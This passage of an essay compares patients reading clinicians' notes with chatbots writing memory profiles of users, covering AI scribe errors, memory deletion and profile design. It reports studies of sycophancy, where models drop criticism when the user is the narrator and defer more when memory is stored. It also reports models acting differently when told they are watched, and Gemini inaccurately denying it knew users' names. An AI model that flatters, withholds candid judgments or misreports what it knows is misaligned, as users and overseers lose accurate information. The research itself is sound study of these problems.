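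The raters could probably often tell which notes were written for patients, and Meier-Diedrich and colleagues do not report hiding a note's date or source from them. Raters who expected those notes to be kinder might have rated them that way. Still, the fall in demeaning language is one of the largest changes in the table, and it fits what clinicians in several countries say about their own writing.

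A more serious difficulty is that Meier-Diedrich and colleagues took the earlier notes from the clinics' internal system and the later ones from a separate research portal for patients. The clinicians kept writing their usual notes in the internal system, then copied the text into the portal, either unchanged or adapted. The study may therefore compare working notes with versions made for patients, and the working notes may not have changed at all.

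The interviews suggest that at least some clinicians kept two versions of their notes. One psychologist stressed a patient's strengths when writing for the patient and the risks when writing for colleagues. A psychiatrist who would normally write only that he had raised a dose named the drug and the amount on the portal, because the patient had no other document to check. Another clinician complained that opening a second program and writing a suitable note took up to five minutes per patient, which could add 50 minutes to a busy day.

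If the clinicians kept their doubts in the internal system, colleagues lost no information, and the study is reassuring about candour. But then patients were reading a displayed profile, not the notes their clinicians worked from. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues could test this by rating the internal notes from the same months as the portal notes. If the internal notes had also become kinder, access would have changed how the clinicians worked as well as what they showed patients.

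All ten clinicians said the content of their notes had stayed the same, at least to some degree, and the paper concludes that they did not omit critical information. But three described leaving things out on purpose, including their own emotional reactions to a patient, worries about how treatment would go, and suicidality. Five recorded a suspected diagnosis only if they had already discussed it with the patient. Three wrote hypotheses down and made clear that the patient might see things differently.

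These accounts are consistent if the clinicians thought that what they left out was minor, or if they had already recorded it in the internal system. The second explanation is more plausible, because suicidality is not minor. The raters' scores don't settle this, because they measured the language of the notes and not whether anything was missing. The clinicians had also recruited the patients themselves, and patients who were suicidal or psychotic could not take part, so the clinicians would have had fewer frightening things to write.

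### When a rule about tone becomes a rule about content

Tone and content can be hard to separate because some words carry both. "Patient denies drinking" sounds like a line from a trial, but a colleague can also learn from it that the doctor asked, the patient said no, and nobody has checked. If the doctor writes "does not drink" to be polite, she presents the patient's statement as fact. "Reports that he does not drink" is polite and keeps the information.

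A change of wording can also add content. "Noncompliant" means only that a patient is not following advice. "Stopped the tablets because they made her sick" is kinder and gives the next doctor something to act on. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with trainee doctors, one of whom recommended describing what stands in a patient's way instead of using a label.

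Vanka and colleagues drew up ten guidelines from four discussion groups with 27 people: patients, experienced doctors, medical teachers and trainees. Most are about tone, such as avoiding judgmental words. One is "Say what you write and write what you say". A patient explained that a note probably shouldn't contain anything the clinician hadn't discussed with the patient, such as that an illness is terminal.

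A doctor can follow this rule by saying more during the visit, which would help many patients, or by writing less, which is quicker. Suppose she has ten minutes with a man who has lost weight, and she thinks there is a small chance of cancer. Discussing it properly would take most of the visit, so she orders a blood test and writes "weight loss, check bloods". She has followed the rule, but the colleague who receives the result while she is on holiday doesn't know she was checking for cancer.

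Blease, Torous and Hägglund strongly oppose leaving out possible diagnoses for this reason. They say notes support the doctor's own memory and reasoning as well as informing others, and they think she can list a frightening possibility honestly while reassuring the patient. The man's doctor could write that cancer is unlikely and that the blood test is a precaution. This takes skill and a little time, and 37% of the physicians in the survey by DesRoches and colleagues already spent more time on their notes because patients could read them.

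### Why a missing suspicion is hard to detect

Researchers have learned far more about changes in the tone of notes than about changes in their content. They can detect softer wording by comparing old notes with new ones, for example when "refuses" becomes "prefers not to". The same comparison can't reveal a suspicion that a clinician left out, because a note that doesn't mention psychosis looks the same whether the clinician suspected it and kept quiet or never thought of it. The lack of proof that clinicians censor their notes is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

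Researchers could count how often suspicions appear in notes before and after patients gain access, but they would need thousands of notes. Suppose clinicians recorded a serious suspicion in 5% of notes before patients could read them, then began leaving out a quarter of these suspicions, lowering the share to 3.75%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 4,200 notes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The German study had fewer than 500 from each. The oncology studies had enough notes, but they counted characters and phrases, and leaving out "possible lymphoma" would shorten a note of more than 6,000 characters by only 17.

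Even a large study would have to rule out other reasons for the fall, such as healthier patients or better tests. Opening notes at different clinics at different times, in random order, would help, because the clinics where patients could not yet read their notes would show what was changing anyway.

Researchers could find out more directly what a clinician suspected, without relying on her note. They could ask her in confidence, straight after a visit, which conditions she was considering, and then check how many she wrote down. However, a doctor who has just told a researcher what she suspects may be more likely to put it in the note. Researchers could also send actors posing as patients, as in the study that found doctors recording examinations that never took place. An actor could describe symptoms that should make any competent doctor think of cancer, or of violence at home, and the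 researchers could compare what doctors wrote at clinics with open and closed notes.

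## How an AI system writes when the user will read it

A doctor may leave a suspicion out of a note partly because she will have to face the patient who reads it. A language model doesn't have to face the user, but what it writes about them can still change when they will read it. The company may tell the model who the reader is, train it on people's ratings, which tend to favour agreeable text, or edit the text before showing it. Editing doesn't change the system's model of the user, so conclusions that the company cuts can still affect answers. Training changes the language model itself and may soften even the notes that no user will see.

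### Telling the model who will read

Language models learn to write from human text, and people write differently to someone than about them. An instruction such as "the user will see this" might therefore be enough to make a model write more tactfully.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, came closest to testing this. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and gave each post to seven models from 2024 and 2025 in two ways. In one version, the model had to comment on the actions of an unnamed narrator. In the other, it received the post as a message from the user, with no further instructions. Criticism of the narrator often disappeared when the narrator was the user. The share that disappeared ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Criticism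 that appeared only when the narrator was the user was much rarer, and Claude made none.

One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal when the post was presented as someone else's story, but when it was presented as the user's own, the model mentioned that jurors should be impartial.

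Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because only the first version asked for an assessment. A reply to the user that ignored the question of blame was therefore not necessarily evasive. Li and colleagues counted such silence as withheld criticism, which is reasonable if the concern is candour. A doctor who omits a suspicion can also lack candour without writing anything false.

Telling a model it has an audience also changes its style. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) describes 100 sessions in which copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. When the instructions said that researchers were monitoring and evaluating the debate, the models' vocabulary became about 24% to 25% more varied between the first round and the last. When the instructions mentioned only a passive audience, the increase was 17.7%, and the messages were longer. The effect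 on vocabulary was modest (p = 0.031), and neither vocabulary nor message length can show whether a model left anything out.

Both experiments suggest that a sentence or two about the reader can change what a model writes, but neither had a model describe its user.

### Training on what people like

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people rated flattering answers as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore tend to get a more flattering model, even if nobody there wants one.

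Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, recalled that the team first planned to let users see and edit what the system had written about them (Willison, 2025). People objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it". The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* adds that Parakhin blamed the same reactions for the heavy training towards flattery that followed. This is one man's account in posts on X, and the two reports disagree about whether he meant Bing (Willison) or ChatGPT (The Decoder).

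A model that has learned to avoid unwelcome descriptions may also avoid them in notes that only the system will use, even if it is told that the notes are private. Leaving out "has narcissistic tendencies" would do little harm, because a few chats are a poor basis for saying that about anyone, but if the notes omit "has stopped taking her tablets", that could matter a great deal in the next conversation about her health.

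### Why memory makes flattery worse

Researchers call telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*, and several studies have found more of it when a chatbot has stored information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examined the chats of 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in several models. However, a memory profile did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is bad at writing profiles, and information about the user did not increase agreement in GPT-5.1.

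The way software writes memories seems to contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems on invented conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they received the earlier chat itself, and the step that extracts memories from a conversation contributed substantially. One remedy was to include the chatbot's side of the conversation. This probably helps because a note such as "believes antibiotics cure colds" keeps the user's mistake but drops the chatbot's correction.

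*PersistBench* (2026) describes three ways stored memories lead to flattery. A model may repeat a strong belief the user once expressed, praise something the user identifies with, or defer to expertise the user has claimed. The test's questions had objective answers, and none asked for a reply from the user's point of view.

Memories of a user's mood have a similar effect. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment after adding a line about how the user had been feeling to the model's background instructions, as a chatbot's stored memory might be added. A line mentioning loneliness raised the share of criticisms that disappeared by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion, while Claude and Llama changed least.

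These findings complicate the case for letting users edit their profiles. Someone who replaces "often misreads contracts" with "experienced negotiator" has added the kind of entry that leads a model to defer to the user. The answers should improve if the correction is true, but if it is merely flattering, the user gets worse advice about contracts.

### What companies keep out of view

A company can also let a model write frankly and then control what reaches the reader, sometimes with only an instruction. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), an AI agent in a shared virtual world had profiles of two people, and one of them asked it about the other. When asked 80 questions about things the second person had never said aloud, the agent revealed the answer 47.5% of the time. An added instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%, and a stricter one cut it to 8.8%,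 though the agent still had both profiles. The experiment tested what one person could learn about another, but a company could use a similar instruction to control what users learn about themselves.

OpenAI's help page doesn't explain which details it considers "unsuitable" for ChatGPT's memory summary. They could include a guess about the user's health, something about another person, or a technical note that a reader wouldn't understand. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the record is harder to audit now that it is an evolving profile instead of a list of separate memories.

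Companies make the same choice about the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed users a model-written summary. It cited user experience, its competitive position and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the reasoning to suit users' preferences, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text that might result. Anthropic showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, though it warned that people might study the text to find ways around the model's safeguards. With the next generation of Claude, it had a smaller model condense the longest passages.

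The objection is that users see an edited account of the reasoning and can't tell what was left out. If the reasoning includes "she may be chronically ill, so keep the tone gentle", the woman with the sick-leave note might see only "choosing a considerate tone". That summary is accurate, but it omits what the model inferred about her. Showing her the full reasoning might not work for long, because training pressure on visible reasoning can make it less informative.

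### A polite profile and a working one

Suppose a chatbot's memory page describes a user as someone who "values reliability and likes concise emails". Even if this is accurate, the model can still write her an apologetic draft, because it also draws on memories the page omits, her old chats, and what it infers from the message she just sent.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured part of this gap in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026 they chatted with each product as two invented people, whose personal details were unusual enough that a chatbot was unlikely to guess them. On average, the memory that users can see contained about 20% fewer details than the product had stored. The chatbots revealed some details, including some about health, under adversarial questioning but not when the researchers simply asked.

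Most of those details were facts that the invented people had given in their chats. The gap may be larger for inferences, which a product doesn't have to write down. But the tests used only two invented people, and Anthropic changed the design of Claude's memory in August, after the tests.

Asking the chatbot is no more reliable than reading the page. In the 2025 test by Wang and colleagues, 400 participants asked Gemini whether it knew their name. It told 333 of them that it did not, although it probably had access to the name on their Google accounts. It gave the other 67 a name, but 19 of them got the wrong one. Yet OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's new memory, suggests that people who want more than the highlights in the summary "just chat with the model".

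The same announcement evaluates the new memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays up to date, but not on whether the summary matches what the model uses. In one example, ChatGPT recommends restaurants with reservations for a traveller's first night in Singapore because the traveller dislikes "cramped solo seating". The example doesn't show whether the traveller said this or ChatGPT inferred it.

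Even a complete memory page would show only what the system holds on the day someone looks. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, notes that such pages do not show what the system has discarded or whether it has ever reinforced an entry. A user could not tell whether an entry was a guess made last week or a conclusion the system had drawn repeatedly for a year.

### Why deleting a line may not remove the inference

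According to OpenAI's instructions, a ChatGPT user who wants to remove a saved memory fully has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared the information. She also has to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that Copilot mentioned a fact again after the researchers deleted it from saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, because the original chat was still there. Deleting only the message that stated the fact would not have been enough either, since a chatbot's replies often repeat what the user said.

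Memory software also makes its own copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that programs such as mem0 give a language model old memories alongside new messages and have it write further memories from both. In one run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting a message leaves all the memories derived from it in place. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 also copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

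Developers can fix much of this by recording where each memory came from. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), researchers deleted a conversation in which a small open model had read a code. One direct question still recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases, but never after the researchers had removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the conversation. However, a code is easy to trace because it is always the same string of characters, and the method remains untested on facts that a summary has reworded.

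An inference is harder still to delete, because there may be no single message that contains it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. The user states each secret outright, but it also follows from ordinary messages that never state it. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. Zhang and colleagues say that deleting a set of messages *X* forgets a secret only if two conditions hold:

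D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

Here *D* is the set of messages that state the secret, and each *S* is a combination of other messages that together imply it. The user must therefore delete every message in *D* and at least one from each *S*.

After Zhang and colleagues deleted only the outright statements of the secrets, the assistants became worse at answering questions about them, by 12 to 50 percentage points depending on the memory system and model. This was mostly because the assistants failed to find evidence that was still there. When the researchers gave the same models the surviving messages that bore on each secret, the models recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages picked by a model still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, although deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough on average.

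Zhang and colleagues designed these conversations so that the secrets could be inferred from the rest of the text. The figures therefore don't measure how often real chats reveal a secret. Still, the line "feels pressure to work when sick" was also inferred from several messages, and deleting it doesn't delete those messages.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of whether a system writes differently about users when they will read the result. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by collecting chats from 100 volunteers and having a model write three profiles of each person from the same chats. The instructions for two of the profiles would say that only the system will read them, and the instructions for the third would say that the user will read it. Everything else would stay the same.

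The second private profile is there because models give different answers from one run to the next. Raters who don't know which profile is which would mark each inference in the first private profile as kept, softened or gone in the other two. They would mark "probably has a chronic illness" as softened if it became "may have a health condition", and as gone if it became "has had a fever twice", because that only repeats what she said.

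Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system's first private profile of a woman contains 40 inferences. A second private profile omits 6 of these, and the profile written for her omits 16. Since about 6 would be missing anyway, the system probably left out about 10, a quarter of the list, because she would be reading. Researchers would do the same subtraction for inferences that the system softened.

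They would then have to find out whether the missing inferences still affect the system's answers. For each one, they could write an ordinary question whose answer should depend on it. For the chronic illness, they might ask, "Should I sign up for a half marathon in the spring?" and count how many replies suggest seeing a doctor first. They would need three rates: *a*₀ with no memory at all, *a*₁ with the private profile in memory, and *a*₂ with the profile written for her in memory and her old chats still available, as they would be in many products. The share of the inference's influence that survives is then:

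R = (a₂ − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose 10% of replies suggest a doctor when the system has no memory, 60% do with the private profile, and 45% do in the last condition. R is then 35/50, or 0.7, and she would read a profile that doesn't mention illness but get answers that mostly assume it. If R were close to zero, the fact that she reads the profile would have changed what the system uses as well as what it displays. That would please people who want to limit inferences, but not anyone who hoped the chatbot would notice an illness.

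Existing studies have worked out parts of the design. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) separates direct questions, such as "What is my race?", from requests for advice or recommendations that should depend on the answer, because models may refuse the direct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies sycophancy, gives a model no description of the user, the right one, or one of a very different person. Giving the model a stranger's profile here would show whether the half-marathon advice depends on this woman's profile or would change with any profile.

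Comparing the private and shared profiles would miss anything that training had already removed from both. Probes of the model's internal activations could help, but only for the few attributes they cover. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the inferences missing from the shared profile were true, so the volunteers should describe their health, work and moods in a questionnaire before the model writes about them.

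Outside researchers could run the test on open models today, but they can't run it properly on ChatGPT because they can't change the instructions it follows when writing memories. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memories, but the results were only about 60% similar to the originals. OpenAI could run the test itself, as could any company that writes memories about its users. Europeans can try a rougher version by requesting their data, which should include the profile the company actually uses, and comparing that profile with the summary in their settings.

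## How far the medical findings apply to AI systems

Most of the research on open notes dates from when clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that records a consultation and drafts the note with a language model. The doctor should check the draft before signing it, and the patient may then read it online. This is the closest parallel in medicine to a chatbot writing about its user.

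### Notes that AI drafts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, none with a real patient. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for mistakes, and two models then tried to refute each candidate that seemed important. At least one mistake survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor among the authors and a clinician from outside the study checked samples of the surviving mistakes and confirmed 32 of 33.

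The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues told the reviewing model to be lenient and changed nothing else, it confirmed 79% of a sample of candidates instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they rechecked contained a mistake, so 31.3% is near the bottom of the range.

Doctors who rated their own drafts found problems about as often. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts in 2024. They found some risk in 32% of them. In 18%, the scribe had left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained invented content. One draft attributed the spouse's anxiety medicine to the patient. The doctors thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could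 do serious harm if left uncorrected.

Correction depends on the doctor's review, and some doctors review lightly. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use scribes; 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. At Davis, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor had figures. If those drafts contained serious errors as often as the rest, about eight notes in every thousand entered the record with a serious error and no edits. That figure could be too high, because doctors have less reason to edit a correct draft. The total share of notes with an uncorrected serious error could still be higher than eight in a thousand, because a doctor who fixes one sentence may miss another.

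Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so the gap between AI scribes and human writers is smaller than these numbers suggest. A scribe company's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. But HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which 11 AI scribes scored below 18 human note-takers on the same five cases. Scribes may be weakest on some of the subjects that upset patients most. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026), Ontario's auditor general tested 20 vendors' scribes on simulated conversations, and 17 missed key details about mental health.

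Some of an AI scribe's mistakes are inferences that look like observations. A clinician told TechTarget that a scribe had recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that reviewers should not treat reasonable medical inference as fabrication, and Fox and colleagues report that this choice alone can change the rate of flagged errors nearly fourfold. That rule is sensible for judging whether a note is clinically sound, but a patient also needs to know who drew the inference. A doctor in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". If the doctor doesn't catch such a line, the patient reads the program's guess as her doctor's opinion.

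Scribes may also change which suspicions reach the record. A scribe works from what is said aloud, so a doctor who would rather not mention a suspicion, such as cancer, in front of the patient has to remember to type it in later. KFF Health News describes a doctor who now says her examination findings aloud so that the scribe can record them. Her patients hear the findings before they read them, which would suit the patient in the study by Vanka and colleagues who wanted nothing in a note that the clinician had not discussed.

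The evidence that patients catch a scribe's mistakes consists of individual stories. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes one from a patient who spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected. That patient worked in health care, like many of the people who report errors in ordinary notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that dropped the first word of "null demyelination", so the record listed nerve damage that the test had not found. We can't tell from these stories how many mistakes patients miss. Still, patients are well placed to check a scribe because they heard the same conversation, and they can spot some errors without medical training, such as a note that wrongly calls them vegetarian.

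Many patients do not know that there is an AI scribe to check. Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had seen a clinician in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any scribe. Many of them had probably seen a doctor who did not use one, so the figure does not show how often clinicians hid a scribe from patients. 81% wanted clinicians to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent. In the United States, AARP found that only 9% of adults aged 50 and over say a provider has ever explained that AI was part of their care.

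An uncaught error can become more credible as other software reuses it. Slides published by the National Academies describe how the next AI summary, drawing on the earlier notes, presents the mistake as confirmed history, just as two doctors took the doubtful penicillin allergy for a fact. Chatbots run the same risk when they write new memories from old ones, with no doctor signing the results.

### Plain-language versions

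Language models can also rewrite a note so that the patient understands it. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simplify an invented Italian hospital letter. They gave 341 adults one version or the other, depending on whether the person's age was odd or even, and did not mention AI. The median score on questions about the letter was 4 out of 5 with the simplified version and 2 with the original. The difference was larger among readers with no background in health care (3.5 against 1) than among those with one (4 against 3). Xi (2026) summarises a study of discharge notes in which people with limited health literacy benefited most. If these results hold for real patients, simpler versions could narrow the gap between readers who find mistakes in their records and those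 who don't.

Understanding a report better does not necessarily make people calmer about it. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people online to read either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simplified version of it. Those who read the simplified version understood it slightly better (5.78 against 5.61 out of 7) but were about as anxious (3.24 against 3.23). People who understood more were a little more anxious, though the link was weak and the scan was not their own. However, RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a test with three lung-screening reports in which the AI versions lessened people's concern. The two results are compatible if plain language calms readers when the original sounds worse than it is and worries them when the jargon hid bad news.

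Trials with patients' own documents would be a better test. CenterWatch lists one at the University of California, Los Angeles, which planned to enrol 460 people and add AI summaries to eye patients' notes. Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, describe two trials planned in Germany. Staff in those trials would check each translation before the patient sees it, whereas nobody would check a chatbot's explanations of its own inferences.

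### Where a chatbot differs from a clinic

Medical care and chatbot use are starting to overlap. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 19% of American adults use chatbots to interpret test results, and that ChatGPT users can now link their medical records. A chatbot's model of a user can therefore include a doctor's suspicions. But chatbots still differ from clinics in ways that affect how far the medical findings apply to them.

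Clinicians can lose their licence and have a duty to act in the patient's interest, whether or not the patient reads the notes. A chatbot company has weaker duties towards its users and may make money from what it infers about them. No professional signs the inferences either, so the user is often the first person who could notice that one is wrong. Both differences strengthen the case for showing users the inferences. But a company also gains from a pleasing profile, and people rate flattering descriptions as more accurate. This makes the profile a company shows less trustworthy, which is a good reason to have auditors as well.

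A patient who misreads a note can bring it up at the next visit. The volunteers who took their Alzheimer's risk calmly had a genetic counsellor, and the heart patients in Denver could write to a nurse. A chatbot user has no such follow-up, which weakens the case for showing frightening conclusions without warning. The difference matters little for ordinary conclusions, and a chatbot has the advantage of answering questions at once. But it may give an unreliable account of why it drew an inference, and it cannot order a blood test to check whether the inference is true.

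Patients read a handful of notes a year. If a user sends ten messages a day and the system draws two inferences from each, the user would have 7,300 inferences a year to read, which would take about 20 hours at ten seconds each. Many would be wrong, judging by the ratings in the study by Monteiro and colleagues. A signed note also stays the same, whereas a profile can change overnight, so a user who corrects it has to check it again later. All this weakens the case for showing every inference and strengthens the case for showing the few that affected a particular answer, at the moment they affected it.

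Doctors may write less candidly if patients can read their notes, which matters most because other clinicians rely on those notes. A chatbot's notes about a user are mainly used by the model, which can often infer the same things again from old chats. Less candid notes would therefore do less harm than in a hospital, although omissions could still lead to bad advice. Privacy within a household is a bigger problem for chatbots than for clinics, because a patient has to log in to a portal to see her notes, while a chatbot often stays open on a phone or family tablet. This weakens the case for showing sensitive inferences by default.

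A clinician can take several minutes to write a second version for the reader, but a model can write a second version of everything for almost nothing. This helps readers if the second version is a plain-language guide to the first and the user can open the original. It weakens the case for access if the user sees only the second version, because she would be checking a text that the system may not use. The test with private and shared profiles would measure how far the two versions differ.

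### Design choices for showing and disputing inferences

A display could link each inference to the messages behind it. The vegetarian mistake would be obvious beside the sentence about eating more meat, and a user who had pasted in someone else's job description would see where the wrong detail came from. Fox and colleagues attached evidence from the transcript to every mistake they reported so that others could check their judgment, and users need such evidence too. Links might also ease the unpleasant surprise that participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues described, though that study did not compare inferences with and without links. Links work less well when an inference rests on many messages, and a conclusion that exists only in the model's internal numbers has no specific message to link to.

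Users should be able to dispute an inference as well as delete it. If the woman with the sick-leave note only deletes "may have an ongoing health problem", the model can infer it again from her next fever, whereas a correction such as "my toddler brings viruses home from nursery" would give it evidence against that inference. American and European law already let patients add their own statement to a medical record, and the hospitals that invited reports of mistakes made changes after more than half of them. Vanka and colleagues also suggest two habits that would suit a chatbot. The first is to check old information with the person before repeating it, since, as a trainee doctor pointed out, facts about someone's life five years ago may no longer apply. The second is for clinicians to write from their own perspective. A chatbot's memory could do this by recording that "the assistant guessed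 this from three messages in May" instead of stating the guess as a fact.

Disputes can also do harm. Models tend to defer to what users say about themselves, so an objection from the man who denied a suicide attempt could lead the chatbot to drop a true and urgent suspicion. Keeping both statements, as medical records do, is safer than replacing the older one with the newer. Most disputes don't need to be settled, because a model can take account of both statements, for instance by asking the man how he is before it answers.

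The medical evidence suggests that offering support with sensitive conclusions is better than delaying them. Waiting for test results made many more patients anxious than reading them did, and a delay helps only if someone will call before it ends. The brain scan trial suggests that simpler wording is not enough either. Patients who had read a genetic result alone wanted a clinician involved next time, often just through a message beside the result. A chatbot has no clinician to offer, but it can turn the conclusion into a question, such as "You've mentioned a fever several times this month. Have you been able to see a doctor?" The woman would learn what the system noticed and could answer, whereas the label "possible chronic illness" would just give her something to worry about.

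Some people would rather not know, like the patients in the Leeds trial who feared learning something bad from their records. A company has to ask about this before there is anything to hide, because offering to conceal a conclusion about someone's mental health reveals that there is one. It could ask new users which subjects they want to see inferences about, and let them change their minds later, as some patients did after choosing to read their genetic results alone. Choosing not to see an inference doesn't stop the system from using it, so the company should ask separately whether the system may use it.

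Guarding against other readers is the hardest of these, and it conflicts with the rest. If the system linked its inference "may be in danger at home" to the questions about hostels and cracked ribs that led to it, the link would show a violent husband what his wife had asked. *Empowering patients through clinical notes access* (Yoshimura, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) calls for careful sharing of records with people at risk of domestic abuse. A second password for sensitive entries would stop a husband who picks up the tablet out of curiosity, but not one who makes her type it in. Healthwatch recommends that clinicians switch the scribe off when a patient asks them to for a sensitive topic, and only 23% of the people it polled would be comfortable with a scribe while talking about domestic abuse. The equivalent for a chatbot is a conversation that saves no transcript or memory, but this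 works only if the woman knows to start one before she types her first question. Otherwise the system has to decide for her, and the safest rule is to use the inference in its reply, if replying is safe, and to store nothing about it.
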